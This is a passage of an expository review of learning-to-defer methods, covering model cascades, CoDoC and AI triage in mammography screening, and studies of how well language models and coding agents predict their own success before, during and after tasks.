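
The expert can also be a larger model that costs more to run. In a cascade, a cheap model handles each request first and passes some to a stronger model. This is the same problem as before, with c as the cost of running the stronger model. Suppose c is 0.05 mistakes. If the cheap model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly and the stronger model has a 90% chance, the cheap model should pass the question on. If the chances are 30% and 32%, it should keep the question, because passing it on would avoid only 0.02 mistakes on average, which is less than the cost.

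Many simple cascades pass a question to a stronger model whenever the cheap model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. This sends up questions that neither model can answer, along with those that the strong model could. The method works well only if the cheap model's low confidence usually goes with a large advantage for the strong one. With three or more models in sequence, the value of asking a middle one includes the chance that it will pass the question further up.

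### Choosing what to tell the expert

An expert's chance of success depends on what information she has, and that information can cost money. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a system that chooses both an expert and a source of advice for that expert, before seeing what the advice contains. A fraud detector, for example, might pay for details of the customer's device and send them to one of several models. For each expert, the best policy finds the advice option, which may be no advice, with the lowest combined penalty for errors and fees. It then picks the expert whose best option has the lowest penalty. An expert who is worse without advice can therefore be the right choice if advice helps her enough.

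One natural way to train a system that chooses both an expert and whether to give that expert advice is to multiply a term for each choice in the training loss, but this can make the system pick the wrong expert. Suppose expert A has an expected loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while expert B has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is A without advice. But one version of the training loss scores A at 2√(0.10 × 0.90), or 0.60, and B at 2√(0.20 × 0.20), or 0.40, where lower is better. The system then picks B, because A's score is raised by the option of giving A advice, which the system would never use.

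Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by estimating the error rate of every pairing of expert and advice. Buying every kind of advice for every training case would be expensive, so they use as a reference one expert without advice, whose results are always available. For example, a pairing might fail 10% of the time when the reference expert is right and 60% when the reference expert is wrong. If the reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases, the pairing's error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%.

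One test of the method was on fact-checking, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B-Instruct and DeBERTa-v3-large as the experts and retrieved text passages as the advice. At one level of fees, the average loss was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a more standard method. On fraud detection, it was 0.253 compared with 0.258. These are small gains with small models, so the main contribution is a sound way to set up the problem.

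### Deferral in medical imaging

Medical screening suits this theory well because hospitals record both the doctors' opinions and the eventual diagnoses. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind. Hospitals usually can't modify the diagnostic AI they buy, so CoDoC is a separate program that receives only the AI's score for each image, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease).

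CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease in each past case. For every possible score, it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right, and it defers to the clinicians where they do better. There may be few past cases with the disease, so it smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores. The system typically accepts the AI's verdict at very low and very high scores and defers in between (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

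The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares this practice with the AI alone and with two settings of CoDoC that deferred to the same team of readers.

| Method | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
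|---|---|---|
| Usual double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

One CoDoC setting would have caught about 14 more cancers than double reading in this group, with about 250 more false alarms. The other setting would have caught about as many cancers as double reading, with about 200 fewer false alarms. CoDoC also reduced the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

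Deferral didn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from almost 24,000 people in Bangladesh. With three of the systems, CoDoC correctly cleared 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis, while detecting about as many cases. It gave no improvement with the two strongest systems. To see whether a better rule could help there, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test cases and use up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferring. Even then, it gained almost nothing. Some of the radiologists' opinions may still have been better than the AI's, but CoDoC couldn't identify them from the AI's score.

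The gains from deferring depend on the two parties making different mistakes in a way that the system can predict. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis from liver scans, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. The order of work can matter too. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, an AI model examined chest X-rays for a severe lung condition and deferred to a physician when unsure, which gave an accuracy of 86.9%. When physicians went first and deferred to the AI when unsure, accuracy was 82.4%, below the 84.7% of the AI alone. A plausible reason is that the physicians kept cases on which they were confident but wrong. Each figure is uncertain by about three to four percentage points either way, so only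 the larger differences mean much.

The CoDoC researchers tested the system on historical records, not in a clinic. Later trials of related methods involved patients as they came in for screening. In a trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, whose results the Institut National du Cancer summarises, 31,301 women had mammograms between March 2022 and January 2024. Each mammogram went through both the usual double reading and an AI-assisted process. In the AI-assisted process, mammograms that the AI rated as low risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower in this process. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

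In a randomised trial of over 100,000 women in Sweden, radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*). Over two years, 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 with ordinary double reading (ICT&Health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*).

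These trials are good evidence that an AI can share out work safely in breast screening, but weaker evidence for learned deferral. In both, the AI sorted cases by its estimate of the risk, without estimating how well a radiologist would do on each one. It also helped the radiologists read the remaining mammograms, which probably accounts for some of the benefit.

### Known experts, good records and stable conditions

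The standard theory assumes that the experts are known before training. If a company hires an engineer or replaces its strongest model, the router has no record of the new expert's mistakes. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people's errors tend to follow common patterns. CoDoC gives some support for this, because it improved on every individual reader in the English data, including readers whose opinions it had not trained on. This evidence from human readers doesn't show whether one language model's errors predict its successor's.

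Training also requires the expert's answer and the correct answer to the same case, which makes the data expensive, as Mozannar and colleagues point out. In the English data, the correct answers came from biopsies and more than three years of follow-up. Once a deferral system is in use, the records can become one-sided because the expert sees only the cases the system passes on. Nobody learns how she would have done on the others unless the company sends her a sample of them.

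Finally, past accuracy has to remain a good guide. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied their mammography AI, trained on British and American images, to a new group of American women, its accuracy fell. CoDoC still improved on both the AI and the radiologists there, but only after the researchers retuned it on cases from the new group. An expert's accuracy can also change, for instance if she gets tired or if deferral leaves her with only difficult cases. Montreuil and colleagues list several recent papers that relax these assumptions, including work on experts who vary over time, missing records and changing conditions.

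When a coding agent faces an unfamiliar fault and could hand it to an engineer it has never worked with, it has few records of how well either of them handles such faults. It must estimate the engineer's chance of success from whatever it can find out about her, and its own chance from the fault itself.

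## Predicting success before, during and after a task

The simplest way to measure how confident a language model is of success is to ask it for a percentage. Researchers have done this before, during and after tasks, and compared the answers with the results. Most models overestimate their chance of success, often by tens of percentage points. Their estimates usually rank tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, but in many experiments only slightly better.

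### Early results on short questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. They measured the models' confidence in two ways. P(True) is measured after the model answers a question. The researchers show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability it gives to "true". P(IK), the probability "that I know", is measured before the model answers and depends only on the question.

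The researchers trained a model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. They first had it answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". An extra output attached to the network learned to predict these labels, so its ideal value for such a question was about 67%.

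On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training on other kinds of task, its AUROC was 0.93 on simple arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing short Python functions and 0.62 on school mathematics problems. Calibration was often poor on unfamiliar tasks, and the model was mostly underconfident. When the researchers added arithmetic, programming and story completion to the training, the AUROC on the mathematics problems rose to 0.75, but the model became overconfident on them.

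Larger models did better on almost every measure. They were better calibrated, and their P(IK) generalized better to new kinds of task. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model's ability to check answers improves faster than its ability to produce them. If that had continued, the much larger later models would have estimated their limits accurately.

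The 2022 results already gave reasons for doubt. P(True) was poorly calibrated unless the model first saw worked examples of the task. Models further trained on human preferences also looked badly calibrated, although spreading out their probabilities by a fixed amount largely corrected this. Nearly all models in use today have had such training, and much more of it. The tasks were also short, and none required an agent to work through dozens of steps.

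### Confidence before the work begins

Barkan and colleagues asked later models how confident they were of solving programming tasks before they attempted them. The first experiment used 1,140 Python tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Each model read a task and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt. Separately, it wrote the program, and automatic tests checked whether the program worked. The prompt warned that failing after a positive prediction would be "a very costly mistake". The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before reporting its confidence.

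Every model Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. The improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues saw did not appear in the Llama and GPT families. It did appear among the Claude models, where overconfidence fell with each more capable model and ranking, measured by AUROC, tended to improve. Even so, most Claude models ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did. Part of the contrast between the studies may arise because Kadavath and colleagues trained the network to produce a probability, while Barkan and colleagues asked models without such training to write one down.

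A model that sees only the task description has little information for predicting success, so Kaddour and colleagues let an agent inspect the program first. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. One agent attempted each repair, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that the first would succeed. Before the repair began, the second agent could read the program's files and their history but couldn't run or change anything.

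The models greatly overestimated their success even after reading the code. Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 99% chance of success on average but succeeded on 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted about 70% and achieved 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted about 64% and achieved 27%. Gemini's estimates were almost all the same, so they barely distinguished the tasks it completed from those it failed (AUROC 0.53).

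*Blind Spots* found smaller gaps for a stronger open model on tasks an agent carries out by typing commands. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

### Contracts that can lose money

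An inflated estimate does harm only if the model acts on it, so Barkan and colleagues ran a second experiment to see how models act on their confidence. Each model received nine work contracts in a row. For each contract, it read a Python task, estimated its chance of success, and accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the model's context, so it could learn from them.

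The researchers first found 271 tasks that all their models could solve and 193 that none could. With two kinds of task, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine. They ran one trial for each sequence, so exactly half of the contracts at each position were solvable. They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models that came out later.

A model that accepts everything earns 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 per contract, or zero. A model that declines everything also earns zero. One with perfect self-knowledge earns $1 on the solvable half and nothing on the rest, which averages 50 cents per contract. In general, if a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit in dollars is

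0.5 × (*a* − *b*)

Declining half the contracts at random earns nothing, because *a* and *b* are then equal. A model that can rank tasks benefits from that ability only if it declines some of them. For example, a model with an AUROC of about 0.7 and a low cut-off might accept 96% of the solvable contracts and 85% of the unsolvable ones, earning 5.5 cents per contract. With the same ranking but a higher cut-off, it might accept 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones, earning 15 cents per contract.

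By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 raised their profits a great deal, mostly by accepting fewer contracts. Greater general ability did not guarantee better results, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident, with an average estimate above 50% even on the ninth contract.

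The models' decisions, however, made sense given those estimates. Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much the model had earned so far and, for each group, found the confidence cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions.

The cut-offs also show how a model weighs gains against losses. To maximize its average profit, a model should accept whenever it estimates its chance of success at above 50%. If it accepts only above 70%, then a 70% chance of gaining a dollar must balance a 30% chance of losing one, so losing a dollar counts 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. This explains how a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's confidence could cause a large drop in its acceptance rate, since many of its estimates may have been just above a high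 cut-off and then fallen below it.

Such caution can also offset inflated estimates, just as a higher cut-off would for the overconfident login agent. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the main problem in this experiment was monitoring, while control worked fairly well.

The experiment was easier than real work in three ways. The models learned at once whether each program was correct. The prompt told them that a failure after accepting meant they had been overconfident and should be more careful. The researchers also used only tasks that every model solved or every model failed, and the tasks they left out are probably harder to judge. A company could copy the feedback and the warning, but it can't choose only clear-cut tasks.

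### Confidence during the work

An agent learns more about a software repair once it has found the faulty code and tried something. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether this knowledge improves the agent's estimates of its chance of success. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) for each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it did so again after submitting the repair.

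Most models' estimates did not improve, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. Only four models had significantly better discrimination after the work than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

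The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting point. Barkan and colleagues traced this to how quickly the models' confidence grew. Confidence rose early on repairs that would succeed. It rose more slowly on repairs that would fail but kept rising, so the initial gap between the two later shrank. Several Sonnet models regained some of their ability to tell the two apart when asked to reflect on the submitted repair.

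Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through the task, but they asked a separate agent that read the record of the work so far. In their experiment, average confidence fell.

| Model | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

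The drop in confidence was almost useless for predicting which repairs would fail. It was about as large on repairs that later succeeded as on those that failed, and the two groups' average confidence stayed within five percentage points of each other. An engineer who stopped every Claude run whose confidence dropped sharply would have stopped good repairs as well as bad ones.

The drop in confidence had no statistically significant link to the outcome for GPT or Gemini. Claude showed a weak link (p = 0.04), but in the wrong direction, with confidence falling by 46 points on successful repairs and 38 on failed ones. Gemini's AUROC did rise, from 0.49 to 0.64, but that figure is very uncertain because only 22 of its repairs succeeded.

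Confidence rose for the Claude models in one experiment and fell for a Claude model in the other, but the experiments used different models and tasks. The working agent rated itself in the first experiment, while in the second a separate agent was instructed to look for signs of confusion. An agent looking for confusion in a long record of trial and error will probably find some, even if the repair works.

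*Last Step Matters* found a similar weakness in agents that search the web for obscure facts. It tested five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6. Halfway through a search, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the searches succeeded. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 at that point and reached 0.85 at the end of the search.

This is probably because these agents often change direction. On one set of questions, 87% of searches contained at least one explicit change, such as a remark about trying a different approach, with an average of 8.5 changes per search. An agent may have 70% confidence in a line of inquiry that it drops two steps later, so that confidence has little bearing on the final answer. In work that changes files, early choices are harder to undo, and agents switch less often. Halfway through command-line tasks, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78,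 so useful warnings partway through a task are possible in at least some kinds of work.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* points out that an AUROC computed by pooling estimates from different steps of a run can confuse foresight with the depth of the run. Suppose failed runs tend to be long, and confidence falls a little with every step whether or not the run succeeds. The pool will then contain many low estimates from failed runs, which gives a good AUROC even if confidence cannot distinguish failed from successful runs at the same step. The results above avoid this by comparing runs at the same step or the same fraction of the way through. But an agent doesn't know during a run what fraction it has completed, so it could not directly use a rule based on such fractions.

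### Reviewing the finished work

Judging a finished repair should be easier than predicting whether an attempt will succeed, because the reviewer can see the patch. Kaddour and colleagues tested this with two kinds of review. In the ordinary review, an agent read the task and the patch, explored the modified program and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. In the other, they prompted the agent to look for bugs, overlooked cases and gaps before giving its estimate. The agents could not run the tests in either review. The table gives the average prediction, with the AUROC in brackets.

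| Model | Actual success rate | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Claude's AUROC, for example, could plausibly lie between 0.49 and 0.78 before the work and between 0.42 and 0.67 in the ordinary review. The experiment does show that seeing the patch gave no clear advantage.

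Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a neat patch makes the reviewing agent more confident and draws its attention away from what makes the task hard. In one repair to a web browser, the agent put the chance of success at 45% before the work because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. After seeing a patch that looked sensible, it put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

Looking for bugs reduced the average estimate by 12 to 15 points, which brought all three models' estimates closer to their actual success rates. For example, another failed patch added a missing field to the list of data that a library catalogue retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it found that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results.

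A reviewer's average confidence could fall because it is finding real faults or because it is marking every patch down. Marking every patch down improves calibration when most patches fail, but it doesn't help an engineer choose which patch to check. The review helps her choose only if confidence falls further on bad patches than on good ones.

Kaddour and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing how far confidence fell on patches that worked and patches that did not. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the prompt lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. Adjusting the ordinary estimates to fit known results gave much better calibration, with an average gap between confidence and success rate of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But this adjustment can't make the estimates better at ranking good patches above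 bad ones. With an AUROC of 0.58, the adjusted estimates would probably all be close to 35%, much like those of Agent A, which gave every fault 50%.

The other two models may have found real faults. Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Their AUROCs also rose, but the differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), since there were only 22 and 27 good patches. Bug-finding prompts clearly reduce overconfidence, and they might improve discrimination in some models. They also raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

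In a test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident about their own patches and each other's. GPT gave its own patches an average estimate of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. The overconfidence therefore can't be blamed only on models favouring their own work, and getting a second opinion from another company's model would not have solved the problem.

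Agents that search for facts seem to judge their finished work much better, with an AUROC of 0.85 in *Last Step Matters*. This may be because they can check a candidate answer against each clue in the question, such as whether a headmaster taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. A reviewer who cannot run a patch has to imagine how it will behave. The search agents were still overconfident at the end, with an average confidence of 65%.

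### Comparison with people

People are overconfident too, so some of these failings may not be unique to machines. In a 2025 study, Trent Cash and three colleagues asked people and four chatbots, both before and after each task, how well they would do or had done on trivia questions, football and Academy Award predictions, and a game of identifying hand-drawn sketches. According to Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article on the study, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people and chatbots had similar success rates overall, and both tended to be overconfident beforehand.

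People and chatbots revised their estimates differently after doing the task. Cash described a typical person as expecting 18 right answers, getting 15 and then estimating 16. The chatbots tended to become more overconfident. The worst case was Gemini, which expected to identify about 10 of the 20 sketches in the sketch game, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14.

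Barkan and colleagues, who discuss the same study, report that the chatbots were usually at least as good as people at telling which of their own answers were right. People were better at revising their overall estimate after trying the task.

These chatbots are now old, and guessing sketches has little in common with repairing software. Barkan and colleagues didn't test human engineers, explaining that long coding tasks would make the comparison expensive. It's therefore unclear whether an engineer who had spent a few minutes reading about one of these faults would predict her own success better than the agents predicted theirs. Barkan and colleagues also mention evidence that a small share of people are well calibrated but most are not. A company deciding who should assess its agents' work would want to know how its own engineers compare.

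### Estimates that are too low

AI systems are often overconfident, but not always. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate was ten points too low three-quarters of the way through its repairs, and the models of 2022 were mostly underconfident on unfamiliar tasks. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a different case, where an agent worked out a good answer and then didn't trust it.

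The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 to forecast events. One question, set in October 2025, was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had usually drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives about 1.34 million. It then dismissed the ratio as unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than 2 million people voted.

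Since 1.34 million is barely above the threshold, a forecast near 50% would have been reasonable. But the agent forecast 25%, which makes a total below the threshold three times as likely as one above it, even though its own calculation came out above. In another case, it correctly described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution but gave this an 8% chance, and the Council adopted the resolution within weeks.

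These examples do not show how often such errors happen. They come from a review of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, and some events with an 8% chance do occur. They also concern elections and diplomacy, not the agent's own success. But an agent that gives too little weight to a sound calculation could do the same when judging its own work, and would then hand over tasks it had already solved.

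Agents also tend to overestimate how long they will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents to predict how long they would work on each of 222 tasks, including software repairs, desk work and exam questions, then ran each agent on the same tasks with no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error |
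|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times |

The typical error is the factor by which a forecast missed in either direction. The agents' forecasts rose nearly in proportion to the real length of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mainly erred by consistently overestimating by a factor of about three, which a user could correct by dividing its forecasts by three. People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

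An agent that forecasts a long working time may still expect to finish the job. The actual time was also measured only until the agent decided it was done, so if it stopped too soon, a sensible forecast would look too high. An agent can therefore overestimate both its working time and its chance of success on the same task.

These agents seem to judge elapsed time easily after a task only because the record contains timestamps and other clues. On a smaller set of 23 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of how long it had taken were typically off by 7%. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the clues, its typical error grew to a factor of 5.4. For the other two agents, it was about 2.6. Good after-the-fact estimates can thus depend on evidence that an observer could read just as well, so they don't necessarily show that a model has special knowledge of itself.

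### Tests on the newest models

Most of the models in this section date from 2024 to early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since then. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of how well GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or 5.2, or any Gemini 4 model predicts its own success on long tasks. AgentTime covers two of these models, but its forecasts are of time rather than success. AA-Omniscience shows that some of the newest models can decline to answer factual questions when unsure, but its questions need only short answers.

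The evidence on slightly older models from mid-2026 is mixed. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its finished work, while Claude Opus 5 underrated its own. The second result is unusual, but it covers only finished work, not predictions made beforehand.

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, had GPT-5.6 Sol read complete records of tasks attempted by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, and estimate whether each attempt had succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.57 on software repairs, 0.50 on office tasks and 0.54 on tasks requiring specialised skills. On the office tasks, where 39% of attempts succeeded, its confidence was wrong by an average of 58 points. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B ranked the attempts better, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.66, so a stronger model isn't always a better judge.

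King and colleagues improved the estimates by splitting the question into parts. The claim that a repair succeeded, for example, might become two claims, that the agent removed the fault and that it caused no new one. The judging model searches the record for evidence of each claim and rates them separately. The method then multiplies the ratings. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the average error in confidence on the office tasks fell from 58 points to 24, and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.67.

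Some of this improvement comes from lowering estimates across the board, as the bug-finding prompt did. If a judge gives each of five claims a 90% chance, multiplying them gives only 59%, whether or not the judge has noticed anything wrong. With Qwen3.8-27B, the method greatly improved calibration on all three kinds of task, but AUROC fell on software repairs and hardly changed on the others. With GPT-5.6 Sol, AUROC rose on all three, so that model could apparently find more evidence of failure in the records than its single overall estimate reflected.

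## Whether a model knows itself or only the difficulty of the task

A model can predict its own success fairly well without knowing anything particular about itself. If it recognises which tasks are hard for everyone, it can give itself a low chance of success on those and a high chance on the others, and it will usually be right. An outside observer who judges difficulty well could do the same. Researchers therefore ask whether models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own success that an outside observer of the same task could not obtain.

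Whether a model knows its own abilities or only the difficulty of the task matters a great deal for deferral. Suppose two coding agents, C and D, receive the same 100 faults. Both can repair 50 of them, and neither can repair another 30. Of the remaining 20, Agent C can repair ten and Agent D the other ten. Agent C judges faults only by their general difficulty, so it gives high confidence to the 50, medium confidence to the 20 and low confidence to the 30. Its AUROC is 0.98, which looks like excellent self-knowledge, but it can't tell which of the 20 to pass to Agent D. Either agent alone can repair 60 faults, and with perfect deferral the pair would repair 70. If Agent C has to guess which of the 20 to pass on, the pair repairs 60 on average, so deferral gains nothing.

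Knowing how hard a task is in general is enough for a model to decide when to hand it over if the other party is an engineer who can repair almost anything. It helps very little if the other party is about as capable as the model, because a harder task lowers both parties' chances of success.

### Predicting one another's success

One way to test for privileged self-knowledge is to have models predict each other's success as well as their own. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on records of which questions each had answered correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects.

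When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models. It also scored higher on the exam (83.5% against 78.3%), and a model that knows the right answer can check other answers against it. When the researchers hid the answers and showed only the questions, Llama correctly predicted its own success or failure 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted Llama's 78.2% of the time. The two were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's success.

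This is evidence against a large advantage from private self-knowledge, but the test could have missed a small one. Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model's predictions.

Xiao and colleagues found that past results helped more. They trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. Its AUROC on the answers of Llama3-70B, a much larger model, was 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own untrained confidence. It also outperformed predictors of the same size, each trained on one model's record, by an average of 0.041. Some of what it learned about one model therefore applied to the others.

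An outside model can sometimes help find errors within a text, too. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), the more elaborate detectors were slightly better at locating where false statements began in text by Mistral-7B when they used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters than when they read Mistral's own internal activity. Simpler detectors did slightly better with Mistral's own activity.

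### Reading confidence from internal activity

A model may contain information about its chances of success that doesn't appear in its output. Language models process text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a property of interest from those numbers.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a probe for success. They gave a model thousands of trivia questions and recorded one layer's activations at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. They then let it answer and marked the answers. Next, they averaged the activations for the questions it got right, and did the same for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and a new question scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction:

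score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the new question's activations, μ is the midpoint between the two averages, w is the "right" average minus the "wrong" one, and ‖w‖ is the length of w.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question with activations (5, 1) scores (2.5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5, or 1.5, which is positive, so it lies on the same side as the questions the model got right. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

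The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is for a separate predictor that was given only the question's text. The researchers trained both this predictor and the probe only on trivia questions.

| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
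| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The probe clearly beat the model's stated confidence on factual questions, including kinds it was not trained on. On school mathematics problems it was no better than guessing, and for the other five models its AUROC was at most 0.60. Training it on more trivia questions did not help. A plausible reason is that a model has often retrieved a fact, or failed to, by the end of the question, while success on a word problem depends on working it hasn't done yet. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of question did reasonably well, so the main failure was in generalizing from trivia to mathematics.

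On the trivia questions, the text-only predictor did better than the probe for five of the six models. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, explain how this can happen. A predictor can learn that a model is weak at history and give every history question a low score. It can also learn that yes-or-no questions are answered correctly more often than open ones, because a guess has an even chance of being right. Some datasets list only one of several correct answers, which makes certain kinds of question seem harder than they are. An outsider can use all of these clues, so Seo and colleagues subtract the performance a predictor can reach using only the question before they credit a model with self-awareness.

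A model's internal activity also reflects what is hard for people. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems whose difficulty for school students was known. They trained some probes to predict that difficulty and others to predict how often the model would succeed. The probes predicted difficulty for students better, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' own success rates. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

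GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest figure at its highest reasoning setting and reached 0.58 at its lowest setting. Its success rates came from only five attempts per problem, so noise may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of difficulty. Still, the probes for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty did. The activations therefore contained information about how this model differs from people, though another model's activations might contain the same information.

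### Questions on which models disagree

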